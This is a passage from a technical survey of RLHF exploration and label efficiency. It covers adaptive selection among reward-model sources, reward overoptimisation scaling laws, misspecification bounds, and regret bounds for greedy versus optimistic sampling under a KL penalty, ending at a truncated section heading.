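Huang and colleagues also tried summaries written by T5-base and T5-large, but best-of-32 selection worked better. They suspect that the current policy gives the larger models' summaries such low probability that learning from them is difficult. In the theory, a source is valuable because it supplies good responses that the learner rarely produces. This finding suggests that a small network trained for a few iterations may not be able to use such responses well, even when they reach the labeller.

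As the learner improves, it can surpass a fixed source policy, but best-of-32 sampling selects from the learner's own summaries, so the selected summaries improve too. The scorer's win rate falls towards 50% only when the summaries it scores highest are no better than random samples from the current policy. This may be because the policy has already learned the preferences that the scorer shares with the labeller, and the scorer can't evaluate the remaining differences between summaries.

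### Results on XSum

Each run had three iterations of 10,000 prompts. Huang and colleagues compared the adaptive method with three baselines: no source, ROUGE for every prompt, and T5-large for every prompt. They chose ROUGE and T5-large as the worst and best sources, judged by the quality of a policy trained on each source's scores. Besides DPO, they tested XPO and IPO. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between winner and loser instead of pushing them ever further apart.

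The table shows how often the adaptive method's summaries beat each baseline's on 10,000 test articles, averaged over three random seeds. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Training method | Iteration | Win rate against no source (%) | Win rate against ROUGE alone (%) | Win rate against T5-large alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 52.1 ± 1.2 | 53.1 ± 1.1 | 49.5 ± 0.9 |
| DPO | 2 | 53.3 ± 1.6 | 54.5 ± 1.3 | 49.1 ± 0.4 |
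| DPO | 3 | 54.0 ± 1.2 | 53.3 ± 1.5 | 50.6 ± 0.3 |
| IPO | 1 | 52.3 ± 1.0 | 50.4 ± 1.6 | 49.9 ± 0.4 |
| IPO | 2 | 55.2 ± 1.4 | 52.3 ± 0.3 | 50.1 ± 0.3 |
| IPO | 3 | 55.3 ± 1.1 | 51.8 ± 0.5 | 50.3 ± 0.5 |
| XPO | 1 | 52.3 ± 1.1 | 53.4 ± 0.8 | 50.2 ± 0.3 |
| XPO | 2 | 51.6 ± 1.3 | 54.7 ± 1.6 | 49.1 ± 1.3 |
| XPO | 3 | 52.2 ± 1.6 | 53.8 ± 2.9 | 49.2 ± 1.1 |

The adaptive method beat ordinary online learning in all nine comparisons, but by small margins. A win rate of 54% means 5,400 wins and 4,600 losses on the 10,000 test articles. Three seeds are too few to estimate reliably how much results vary between runs. If the intervals come from the usual normal approximation, correcting for the small number of seeds would make them about 2.2 times as wide, and only three of the nine results would remain clearly above 50%.

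The results give somewhat better support to the claim that the method protects against a bad source. The adaptive method stayed within a point of T5-large alone, with no advance information that T5-large was the best source, and it usually beat ROUGE alone. However, ROUGE is a weak scorer rather than a misleading one. With IPO, the adaptive method beat ROUGE alone by less than it beat using no source, which suggests that even the worst source helped. None of the four sources systematically preferred summaries that the labeller disliked, so the experiment didn't test the method against the most harmful kind of source.

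Huang and colleagues report that the selection rule found the source with the highest win rate, and that every source's win rate against the current policy fell with each iteration. By the third iteration, the DPO version had returned to ordinary online learning. They credit this return for the final win rate of 50.6% against T5-large alone. The evidence for that benefit is weak, because the corresponding win rate is 50.3% with IPO, which is within the margin of error, and 49.2% with XPO.

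All the methods used the same number of labels, so the results show that the sources gave slightly better policies for the same labelling effort, but not how many labels they would save. Over three iterations, the labeller scored 240,000 summaries to produce 30,000 training pairs, each the best and worst of eight. A person who can only compare two summaries at a time would need up to ten comparisons to find each pair, or about 300,000 in total. People would also make mistakes, whereas the simulated labeller always ranked the summaries in the same order.

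The same reward model also judged the final summaries, so the win rates measure how well each method learned that model's preferences. They don't show whether people would prefer the summaries. Through ROUGE and BERTScore, the adaptive method also used human-written summaries, which the baseline without sources did not. This probably explains little of the gain, since T5-large alone did about as well without those summaries. Huang and colleagues left tests on much larger models to future work because of limited resources.

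### Other ways to reuse reward models

*LASeR* (2024), by Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, also uses a multi-armed bandit to select among reward models. Huang and colleagues group it with methods that align a model to the reward models' preferences, whereas their own method uses reward models to learn human preferences faster. If every available reward model favoured long answers, training on the selected one's preferences would teach the policy to write long answers. In the XSum design, the selected reward model could fill half of the eight slots with long answers, but the labeller would still decide which answer was best.

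Research on transfer between languages gives better evidence that a borrowed reward model can reflect what people want. In *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024), Wu, Balashankar and colleagues used a reward model trained in one language to align a language model in another. They tested summarisation and open-ended dialogue, using reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, and found consistent improvements over supervised fine-tuning alone. Human judges confirmed the benefit and sometimes preferred the results to those from a reward model in the target language. The borrowed reward model was useful even when there was no target-language data for supervised fine-tuning.

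*Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, by Hong, Lee and colleagues, reports a similar advantage for reward models trained in English. On Multilingual RewardBench, which tests how well reward models pick the better response in various languages, these models scored 3–4% higher on average than models trained in the target language. An English reward model could therefore be a strong source for a learner collecting labels in, say, Spanish.

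*Reuse Your Rewards* treats the borrowed scores as the objective and uses no preference labels in the target language. Its results make cross-lingual reward models promising candidates for guiding exploration, but they don't show how many Spanish labels an English reward model would save.

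## 2022–2026: how a flawed reward model misleads exploration

None of the XSum sources steered the learner away from the best responses, but one source in the running example does. It scores A, B and C as 0, 3 and 0, while their true rewards are 0, 1 and 3, so it rates B two points too high and C three points too low. At β = 0.5, new labels quickly correct the mistake about B but may never correct the one about C.

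### Overrated responses and missing ones

The source policy answers B 97.6% of the time, so the labeller sees B very often. If the source's scores were right, B would beat A in 95% of comparisons, but it wins only 73%. After 20 comparisons, the results are typically more than 200 times as likely under the true difference in reward as under the source's. Collecting these comparisons takes about 23 rounds if the second response in each pair comes from the reference policy.

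C, by contrast, gets few labels. If the source policy generates both responses in each pair, there is a 58% chance that C never appears in 1,000 rounds, in which case there are no labels to correct its score of 0.

The KL penalty limits how much a source can reduce a response's probability, here to a factor of 403. At β = 0.1 the limit is a factor of ten trillion, which is too large to offer any practical protection.

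Correcting B's score can also help correct C's. If the learner starts from the source's scores and the labels lower B's score to 1, the new policy gives C in 0.6% of responses, 24 times as often as before, and the learner starts to receive labels on C. But this depends on C's reference probability, which is one in a hundred here. If it were one in a billion, the policy would still almost never give C after B's score was corrected.

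### When a better policy is a worse guide

TPO chooses sources by value because a policy's value gap limits how badly it can cover the optimal policy. But the limit is loose, and in the example some sources with higher value cover the optimal policy worse. The last column of the table gives the number of labels needed to estimate C's reward with a standard error of 0.1, if the learner already knows the rewards of A and B and draws both responses from the policy.

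| β | Policy | Probability of C | Value gap | Coverage coefficient | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Reference policy | 1% | 0.741 | 52 | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | Source scoring 0, 3, 0 | 0.03% | 1.003 | 1,930 | 1.8 million |
| 1 | Reference policy | 1% | 0.177 | 3.09 | 100,000 |
| 1 | Source scoring 0, 1, 0 | 0.87% | 0.127 | 3.30 | 100,000 |
| 1 | Source scoring 2, 3, 0 | 0.12% | 0.155 | 20 | 730,000 |
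| 1 | Source scoring 0, 3, 3 | 6.9% | 0.472 | 1.8 | 9,100 |

The source that scores responses A, B and C as 0, 1 and 0 gets the difference between A and B right. It shifts answers from A to B in the right proportion, so its value gap is 28% smaller than the reference policy's, but its coverage is slightly worse. The number of labels needed stays about the same only because C is compared with B more often, and B's reward is closer to C's. With scores of 2, 3 and 0, the source still gets the difference between A and B right and beats the reference policy on value, but learning about C takes seven times as many labels.

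The source in the last row overrates B by two points. Its value gap is more than twice the reference policy's, so a rule based on value would reject it. But using it reduces the number of labels by a factor of eleven.

These reversals occur because C contributes little to the value gap when a policy rarely gives it. At β = 1, a policy that never gives C has an infinite coverage coefficient, but its value gap is only 0.16 if it keeps A and B in the right proportion.

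A source's value is misleading mainly when comparing mediocre sources. At β = 1, any policy that produces C at most 1% of the time has a value gap of at least 0.123, so a source with a gap of 0.05 must produce C fairly often. If a learner's best source is only slightly better than the reference policy, its value does not guarantee this.

### Training on the scores themselves

Responses that a flawed reward model overrates do more harm when the model is the objective than when it is only a guide. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this harm in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so the team used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters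 on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised a policy against each proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling.

The gold score showed overoptimisation, first rising and then falling as optimisation against the proxy continued. Let d be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The gain in gold score followed

d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n sampling and

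d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, but the one for best-of-n also passed a proper test. They chose it using data with n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. By this formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and vanishes at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence.

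Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their policies could move further before the gold score fell. More data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted preferences barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

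In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. It only made training converge earlier, much like early stopping, though they warn this may depend on their training settings. Overoptimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges quality.

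### What fresh labels repair

Online RLHF can correct the objective as it goes, by retraining the reward model on the responses that the policy has begun to favour. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit under simplifying assumptions. Training covers the distance d in k equal stages, each with a new reward model, and a and b stay the same throughout. The gain for reinforcement learning is then

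d · (a − b · log d + b · log k).

This amounts to repeating the early, productive part of the curve k times, so the peak is k times as far away and k times as high. Ten stages would give ten times the gain, which is hardly believable, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of stages. The formula also leaves out the number of labels needed. Keeping a and b constant means that every new reward model is as good as the first, which presumably takes about as many labels each time.

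Retraining the reward model does not change the term with a. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in this term to noise in the reward model. If a proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, responses chosen for high scores tend to have positive noise as well as high true reward. When the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, the true reward rises on average by only half as much as the proxy's score. A new reward model with just as much noise has the same problem.

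Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a much less hopeful estimate of what additional labels can achieve. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and M comparisons reveal something about at most 2M responses. If a fraction p of responses is relevant to any given prompt, the average gain over the reference policy is at most

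σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the permitted KL divergence. The logarithm appears because the best of n normal draws lies only about σ · √(2 log n) above the average. With p = 1, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data by just 10%. The result also suggests a rule for the KL budget. Ten times as many labels justify about 2.3 more units of divergence (log 10), and beyond that the policy risks overoptimising.

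Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M explained 99.0%, too close to √(log M) to tell which fitted better. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M. The peaks slightly overstate what a developer could achieve, because the team located them with the gold model, which a developer wouldn't have.

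The estimates of ten times the gain and 10% more gain apply to different situations. Gao and colleagues assume fresh labels wherever the policy has moved. Aouad and colleagues assume the pairs were chosen without knowledge of their rewards, and their experiment drew every response from a fixed reference policy. They leave adaptive collection, which online RLHF uses, to future work. Their model also rules out learning about one response from labels on another. Neither calculation therefore predicts how much online RLHF gains from additional labels.

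New labels cannot correct a reward model's errors if the labellers make the same errors. Gao and colleagues point out that their gold labels are correct by definition, so their experiment leaves out cases where people choose a response that only appears to be what they want. If labellers reliably prefer confident answers to correct ones, more labels will train the reward model to score confident answers higher.

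### When no candidate reward is correct

The guarantees for XPO and TPO assume that the optimal policy is among the candidates. If the learner's own reward model cannot represent people's preferences, some error remains however many labels the learner gets. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse this case for rewards between 0 and 1 in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*. They define ζ as the largest error that the best candidate reward model makes on any prompt and response.

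Their algorithm fits a reward function to the data and adds a bonus for uncertainty plus ζ itself, so that the resulting estimate is still optimistic. It then samples from the policy that is optimal for this estimate. After T rounds, the regret is at most a constant times

(1/β) · (D · log(N·T/δ) + T · ζ²),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions, D is a version of the eluder dimension and δ is the permitted failure probability. The part with D grows only slowly with T. The part with ζ² grows in proportion to T, so the bound on the average value gap never falls below about ζ²/β, up to a constant. With ζ = 0.1, this floor is 0.02 at β = 0.5 and 0.1 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01 it equals the whole reward range.

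The error appears squared because small mistakes in the reward barely change the optimal policy's value. For small errors, the value gap is roughly the variance of the reward error divided by 2β. A weak penalty (small β) magnifies the mistakes because the policy responds more strongly to the estimated rewards.

This is an upper bound, so a learner may do better, and it has limited relevance to language models. A reward network that misjudges one string of gibberish by 0.5 has a ζ of at least 0.5 unless another candidate gets the string right. At β = 0.5, the bound would then permit a gap of about 0.5 forever, even if no sensible policy would write the gibberish. The algorithm also requires ζ as an input. Hong and colleagues suggest running it with several guesses for ζ and selecting among them, which adds to the regret. Their learner observes noisy numerical rewards instead of comparisons,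 and they name preference feedback and errors measured on the policy's own responses as open problems.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

In the example at β = 0.5, a source that scores A, B and C at 0, 0.1 and 0.3 ranks them correctly. But because the scores are so close together, its policy produces C only 1.8% of the time, and its coverage coefficient is 29. A source with scores of 1, 0 and 3 wrongly ranks A above B, but its policy produces C 37% of the time and its coefficient is 3.1.

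*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect in ordinary RLHF, with a fixed reward model as the objective. It measures *reward variance*, the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's responses. Policy gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's average. If nearly all the policy's responses get the same score, the scores provide almost no training signal.

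Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance. Reducing the variance by a factor of a thousand raises this lower bound tenfold. They also proved, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly. Training with the inaccurate model is fast because it gives one good response a much higher score than all the others.

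They trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, using the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They also trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the differences between the true reward's scores without changing their order. The table shows three of the learned reward models, the compressed reward and the true reward, all converted to the same scale.

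| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on dataset responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from dataset responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

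The compressed true reward improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), one learned model even worked better than the uncompressed true reward. With longer training, policies trained on learned models levelled off sooner, and their true reward could fall. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on dataset responses. The negative correlation comes from a handful of reward models, one of which was deliberately built to be accurate and slow, so it doesn't mean that accuracy generally hurts.

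These experiments measured training time and collected no new labels during training. Their relevance to label efficiency is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one, because a policy that hardly changes keeps producing the same kinds of response for labelling. Razin and colleagues also showed that the best reward model differs from one language model to another, so a public ranking of reward models may not identify the best one for a particular language model.

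### Errors that help

Some errors even speed up learning. In the example at β = 0.5, a source that underrates B by one point but is otherwise accurate has a value gap of 0.04 and a coverage coefficient of 1.6. If it underrates C by one point instead, the gap is 0.23. Underrating B does little harm because B is a mediocre response, and sampling it less often can help.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved that errors in a proxy reward can help policy gradient training without a KL penalty. They consider an excellent response, a mediocre one that the starting policy gives more often, and various bad ones. The gradient weights each response by its advantage over the average multiplied by its current probability, so the mediocre response's probability grows first. Once the policy gives that response almost every time, the gradient nearly vanishes and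 training stalls. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre response the lowest score prevents this stall.

If the excellent response starts with probability p, training on the true reward takes at least on the order of p^(−14/13) units of time, while training on the faulty proxy takes at most on the order of 1/p. The difference can be arbitrarily large, but the proved ratio grows slowly and, ignoring constants, is only about 5 when p is one in a billion. The proof also assumes exact gradients and responses that share no features. In a real network, learning a mediocre answer may help the model learn a better one, and Shang and colleagues found that similarity between the two responses can remove the obstacle.

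Their classification can be misleading when the aim is exploration. An error on a very improbable response counts as benign because training on the true reward would lead to nearly the same policy. But if that response is the best one, both policies would miss it.

Shang and colleagues also tried to base a test for reward models on the theory. Their *harm-aware accuracy* excludes a ranking error when the wrongly favoured response scores below the policy's average, because training is unlikely to promote that response. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared the test's results with the gains in true reward. The new measure usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Developers therefore can't rely on such a test to remove misleading reward models before training starts.

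### Safeguards and their costs

Since screening is unreliable, a learner also needs protection during training, and the simplest way to provide it is to draw some responses from the reference policy. If half of the responses come from the reference policy and half from the source that scores A, B and C as 0, 3 and 0, the coverage coefficient at β = 0.5 is about 101. If only a tenth come from the reference policy, it is 418. Both are far below the 1,930 for the source alone, but higher, and so worse, than the 52 for the reference policy alone.

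Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for TPO against bad sources, in which the error is proportional to 1/α, where α is the reserved share. The number of labels needed therefore grows like 1/α², so reducing the share from a half to a tenth requires 25 times as many labels. However, a large share wastes labels when a source is excellent.

TPO pairs every response with one from the reference policy, which gives further protection against a misleading source. With the misleading source, estimating C's reward takes about 95,000 labels in such pairs, compared with 1.8 million when both responses come from the source. C still appears through the reference policy, and it is now usually compared with B, which makes the comparison more informative. Pairing is less efficient with good sources, and it more than doubles the number of labels needed with the helpful source described earlier. Pairing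 also cannot find a response that the reference policy practically never gives.

The pessimism of RPO and other offline methods protects against overrated responses but makes underrated ones even rarer. Suppose β = 0.5 and the learner knows the rewards of A and B but has no labels on C. If C's reward is 3, a pessimistic learner that assumes it is 0 loses 0.62 per round and gives C only once in about 160 responses. If C's reward is 0, an optimistic learner that assumes it is 3 loses 1.53 per round, but it usually discovers the error after about seven rounds. Its total loss is then about 11, which the pessimistic learner's loss exceeds after 18 rounds.

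Source selection first uses labels on every source, and it can still favour a misleading one, whether it compares them by win rate or estimated value. It also does not help when every source underrates the same response, which may well happen with reward models trained on similar data. In that case, only the reserved ordinary sampling or a deliberate search for uncertain responses can get that response labelled.

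## 2024–2026: when sampling from the model explores enough

Deliberate exploration requires either an estimate of uncertainty or an extra term that makes the training loss harder to minimise. From late 2024, theorists asked whether RLHF needs it, since the KL penalty already forces every sensible policy to keep some randomness. They proved that the penalty reduces the number of labels needed to reach a small value gap, and that a learner can do without an exploration bonus when the penalty is strong. When the penalty is weak, their upper bound on the number of labels is enormous.

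### Small errors cost little under a penalty

XPO is guaranteed to reach a value gap of ε with about 1/ε² labels, the same rate as is usual for maximising reward without a KL penalty. Zhao and colleagues proved in 2024 that the KL-regularised objective needs only about 1/ε labels once ε is small enough.

The improvement arises because the penalty reduces the loss from a wrong reward estimate. Suppose there is no penalty and two responses have nearly equal rewards. With n labels, a learner can't reliably detect a difference much smaller than 1/√n. If it picks the wrong response, it loses the whole difference, so its value gap can be about 1/√n. With a penalty, the learner can divide probability between the two responses, and a small error in the estimated rewards lowers its value very little.

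Zhao and colleagues make this precise. If a policy is optimal for an estimated reward r̂, its value gap is at most

(1/β) · (average of (r̂(y) − r(y))² over responses y from π′),

where π′ is the policy that is optimal for some blend of the estimated and true rewards. Squared errors shrink like 1/n, so the gap does too. In the example with responses A, B and C at β = 1, estimating C's reward as 2.8 when it is 3 gives a gap of 0.0023, and estimating it as 2.9 gives 0.0006. Halving the error takes about four times as many labels, and it reduces the gap almost fourfold.

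No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For rewards between 0 and 1, β below ¼ and ε below 1/256, Zhao and colleagues show that some problems require at least about

log N · min(1/(βε), 1/ε²)

labels, where N is the effective number of candidate reward functions. The two expressions in brackets are equal at ε = β, so the penalty speeds up learning only when the target gap is smaller than β. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.003, the faster rate reduces the number of labels by a factor of 33. At β = 0.003 it saves nothing.

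### Two batches of labels

To reach the faster rate, Zhao and colleagues assume that the reference policy has good coverage, as measured by disagreement between reward functions. Take any two candidate reward functions and let Δ(y) be their difference on response y. For numerical rewards, the condition is that for every response

Δ(y)² ≤ D² · (average of Δ² over responses from the reference policy).

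For comparisons, the definition allows for a constant shift on each prompt.

Their algorithm collects labels in two batches. The first comes from the reference policy, and the algorithm fits a reward function to it and computes the optimal policy for that estimate. This intermediate policy produces the responses for the second batch. A final fit to both batches gives the policy that the algorithm returns. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs

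e^R · (D²/β² + 1/(βε)) · log N

labels. The first batch has to be large enough to bring every reward estimate within about β of the truth. After that, no policy the analysis needs to consider gives a response more than e⁴ (about 55) times the intermediate policy's probability, so the second batch covers all of them adequately. Poor coverage therefore adds to the number of labels instead of multiplying it by the precision required.

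Suppose β = 0.5 and the learner already knows the rewards of A and B. The learner needs about 16,000 labels from the reference policy to estimate C's reward to within 0.5 (two standard errors). It then produces C often, and another 3,500 or so labels from a nearly optimal policy reduce the standard error to 0.1. The total is about 19,500, compared with 100,000 if every label came from the reference policy. For a standard error of 0.05, the totals are about 30,000 and 400,000.

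This is convenient because collecting human labels while a model keeps changing is expensive, and here the model changes only once, between batches. But the first batch relies entirely on the reference policy. If C had a reference probability of one in a billion, D² would be about a billion, and the first batch would be too large to collect. Zhao and colleagues also consider coverage in terms of probability ratios, limited to policies close to the reference policy. Under that condition they obtain the 1/ε rate, but multiplied by the coverage coefficient. They leave open whether the coefficient could be added instead.

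### Logarithmic regret with optimism

The next step was to drop the coverage condition. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, combined the penalty with optimism. Their algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimated reward and samples from the policy that is optimal for the result. For rewards between 0 and 1, its regret after T rounds is at most about

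(1/β) · d · log(N·T),

where d is the eluder dimension. Growth with log T instead of √T corresponds to roughly d · log N / (βε) labels, with no condition on the reference policy. The theorem is for numerical rewards, not comparisons.

This version of the eluder dimension measures how much a class of reward functions can keep surprising a learner. The surprise of a new response y is the largest value of

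Δ(y)² / (λ + sum of Δ² over the responses tried so far)

for any two candidate reward functions, where λ is a small positive constant. It is large when two functions agree on all the earlier responses but disagree on this one. The eluder dimension is the largest total surprise that any sequence of T responses can produce, counting at most 1 for each.

Consider the case of three responses with unrelated rewards between 0 and 1, and λ = 1. Each response contributes 1 the first time, ½ the second time and ⅓ the third, and the total is about 19 after 1,000 rounds and 26 after 10,000. But if every round could bring a response whose reward was unrelated to all earlier ones, the eluder dimension would equal T and the regret bound would be useless. Nobody knows how close a large reward network comes to this second case, since it generalises but can also represent very many functions.

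The proof uses optimism because the error that determines the value gap is an average over the blended policy π′, but the learner collects data from its current policy. Zhao and colleagues show that optimistic estimates let them replace π′ with the current policy. Each round's error then concerns responses the learner is about to try, and the eluder dimension limits the sum of these errors.

They motivate the theory by pointing out that a 52-billion-parameter Claude model and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 improved substantially with only tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps. This is weak evidence for the effect of the penalty, because extensive pre-training could explain both models' efficiency without it.

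### Dropping the bonus

*Greedy sampling* draws responses from the policy that is optimal for the current, unadjusted reward estimate. In ordinary bandit problems, this can fail permanently. For example, a gambler who loses the first time on the better of two slot machines and wins on the other may never go back to the better one. Wu and colleagues point out that the KL penalty prevents the policy from abandoning a response completely, because it limits how far any policy that could be optimal can lower that response's probability.

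They used this fact in 2025 to prove that greedy sampling also has logarithmic regret. Their algorithm pairs each greedy response with one from the reference policy and needs no confidence intervals. The result covers both the Bradley–Terry model and general preferences with cycles, for which earlier bounds grew like √T. In the general case, the learner looks for a policy that does well against its strongest opponent.

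The regret bound for greedy sampling includes a factor that grows exponentially with 1/β, in addition to the eluder dimension. Wu and colleagues compared greedy sampling with optimism in simulations with six actions and β = 1. Regret grew at nearly the same rate for both, and was slightly higher for greedy sampling. This test is easy for greedy sampling because, with rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy at β = 1 produces any response at most about 2.7 times as often as the reference policy.

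### The 2026 proof

Wang and colleagues removed the eluder dimension in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*. They analysed the same comparison algorithm and a simpler version with numerical rewards. The proof for the simpler version has three steps.

The proof first bounds the value gap in round t by S_t/β, where S_t is the average squared error of the current reward estimate on responses from π′.

Next comes a limit on S_t. Standard results on regression show that the current estimate must fit the past well. If one takes its average squared error under each of the t − 1 earlier policies and adds these up, the total is, with high probability, at most

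72 · log(2N·T³/δ),

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. These errors concern the earlier policies' responses, and S_t concerns those of π′. But all these policies are optimal for some reward function between 0 and 1, so the probabilities that any two of them give to a response differ by a factor of at most exp(2/β). S_t is therefore at most exp(2/β) times the error under any earlier policy. Averaging over the earlier rounds gives

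S_t ≤ 72 · exp(2/β) · log(2N·T³/δ) / (t − 1).

The last step adds up the rounds. The sum of 1/(t − 1) from round 2 to round T is at most 1 + log T, so regret is at most

1/β + (72/β) · exp(2/β) · (1 + log T) · log(2N·T³/δ).

The eluder dimension drops out of the bound because the proof doesn't depend on whether a new response resembles earlier ones. Every earlier round counts as a partial sample from whichever policy is being analyzed, and exp(2/β) measures how partial it is. The only remaining measure of the reward class's complexity is the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions.

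For comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, the bound has the same form with different constants. For general preferences, the exponential factor is exp(3/β). Wang and colleagues also improved the older kind of bound for general preferences, which includes the eluder dimension. At β = 1, its coefficient fell from about 8,100 to 2.7.

The constants in the new bound are still large. With 1,000 candidate reward functions, δ = 0.05 and β = 1, the bound on average regret exceeds the whole reward range, which is 1, for the first 360,000 rounds. At β = 0.1, it does so for about 1.4 × 10^15 rounds.

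The proof also doesn't depend on the policy improving during training. It works for labels from any sequence of such policies, including the reference policy in every round. The ratio of any optimal policy to the reference policy is at most exp(1/β), so labels collected entirely from the reference policy would give a smaller bound on the resulting policy's value gap than greedy sampling does. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for fixed datasets, reaching the 1/ε rate without pessimism. These theorems show that a learner can eventually succeed without a bonus, but they give no reason to prefer greedy online sampling to a fixed dataset.

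### Where greedy sampling loses

The next table compares the four results for rewards between 0 and 1. It converts regret bounds into label counts and omits constants, logarithms of T and the shared factor log N.

| Result | Feedback | How the learner samples | Observations needed for a value gap of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Comparisons | Reference policy, then one intermediate policy | D²/β² + 1/(βε) |
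| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Numerical rewards | With an optimistic bonus | d/(βε) |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | Comparisons | Greedily | exp(2/β) · d/(βε) |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | Comparisons | Greedily | exp(2/β)/(βε) |

Wang and colleagues' bounds favor greedy sampling when exp(2/β) · log T is less than about d, the eluder dimension, and optimism when it is greater. With an eluder dimension of 1,000 and 10,000 rounds, greedy sampling has the smaller bound when β is above about 0.43. Under very weak penalties, optimism also has the advantage that its regret is at most about √(d·T) however small β is. Wang and colleagues prove optimistic bounds of this kind for comparisons as well.

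They also ran a small synthetic test with numerical rewards, three contexts (the equivalent of prompts), three actions and five candidate reward functions. Each algorithm ran for 5,000 rounds with ten random seeds, at ten values of η = 1/β from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had substantially lower regret than the optimistic algorithm for small and moderate η, but higher regret once η was large enough.

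Greedy sampling does worse there because tiny errors in the estimates produce extreme policies. At η = 1,000 (β = 0.001), if the learner underrates one of two equally likely responses by 0.01 relative to the other, the policy samples it about 22,000 times less often. The learner then gets almost no data to correct the error. Under a stronger penalty, the same error hardly changes the policy, and a bonus mostly wastes rounds on actions that ordinary sampling would try anyway.

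The experiment supports the predicted reversal, but it can't show where the reversal would occur for a language model. Its learner had only three actions and five possible reward functions, so it had very little to discover. A language model may need a response that ordinary sampling almost never produces, in which case greedy sampling could fail under a much stronger penalty than it did in this test.

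### Why the failure of online DPO is no contradiction

Xie and colleagues proved that online DPO, which has no exploration bonus, can stay stuck for a number of rounds exponential in 1/β. Greedy sampling can get stuck on the same problem. The early labels are uninformative, so a reward function that rates both responses equally fits them as well as the true reward function does.

Logarithmic regret is compatible with this because the greedy bound includes a factor of exp(2/β). At β = 0.01, that factor is about 7 × 10^86, while Xie and colleagues' result covers 134,000 rounds. A learner could be stuck for all of those rounds, or for far longer, without violating the greedy theorem. The logarithm describes how slowly regret grows once the learner has enough data on the good response, and the constant accounts for the wait before that.

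The bounds are far apart because the second step of the greedy proof uses exp(2/β), the worst probability ratio possible under the penalty. In Xie and colleagues' problem, the good response has a reference probability of exp(−1/(8β)). While the learner is stuck, all its data come from the reference policy, so that step could use a ratio of at most exp(1/(8β)), which has the same form as the number of rounds in the lower bound.

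In practice, β is often too small for the greedy theorem to be useful. Xie and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their experiments, which makes exp(2/β) about 5 × 10^8 for rewards between 0 and 1. The exponent is 2R/β for a reward range of R, so a range of 3 raises the value to about 10^26. Foster and colleagues note that online DPO needs few labels when the reward range is smaller than β. The optimal policy then changes each response's probability by at most a factor of 2.7, so learning it takes little exploration, but RLHF also can't change the model much.

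Greedy sampling may still work at β = 0.1. The two-batch result has no factor exponential in 1/β, and for D² = 100 and β = 0.1 its first batch needs about 10,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. Whether ordinary sampling explores enough therefore depends on how well the reference policy covers good responses. The greedy theorems assume only the coverage that the penalty guarantees, which is very little at small β.

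### What good coverage does for computation

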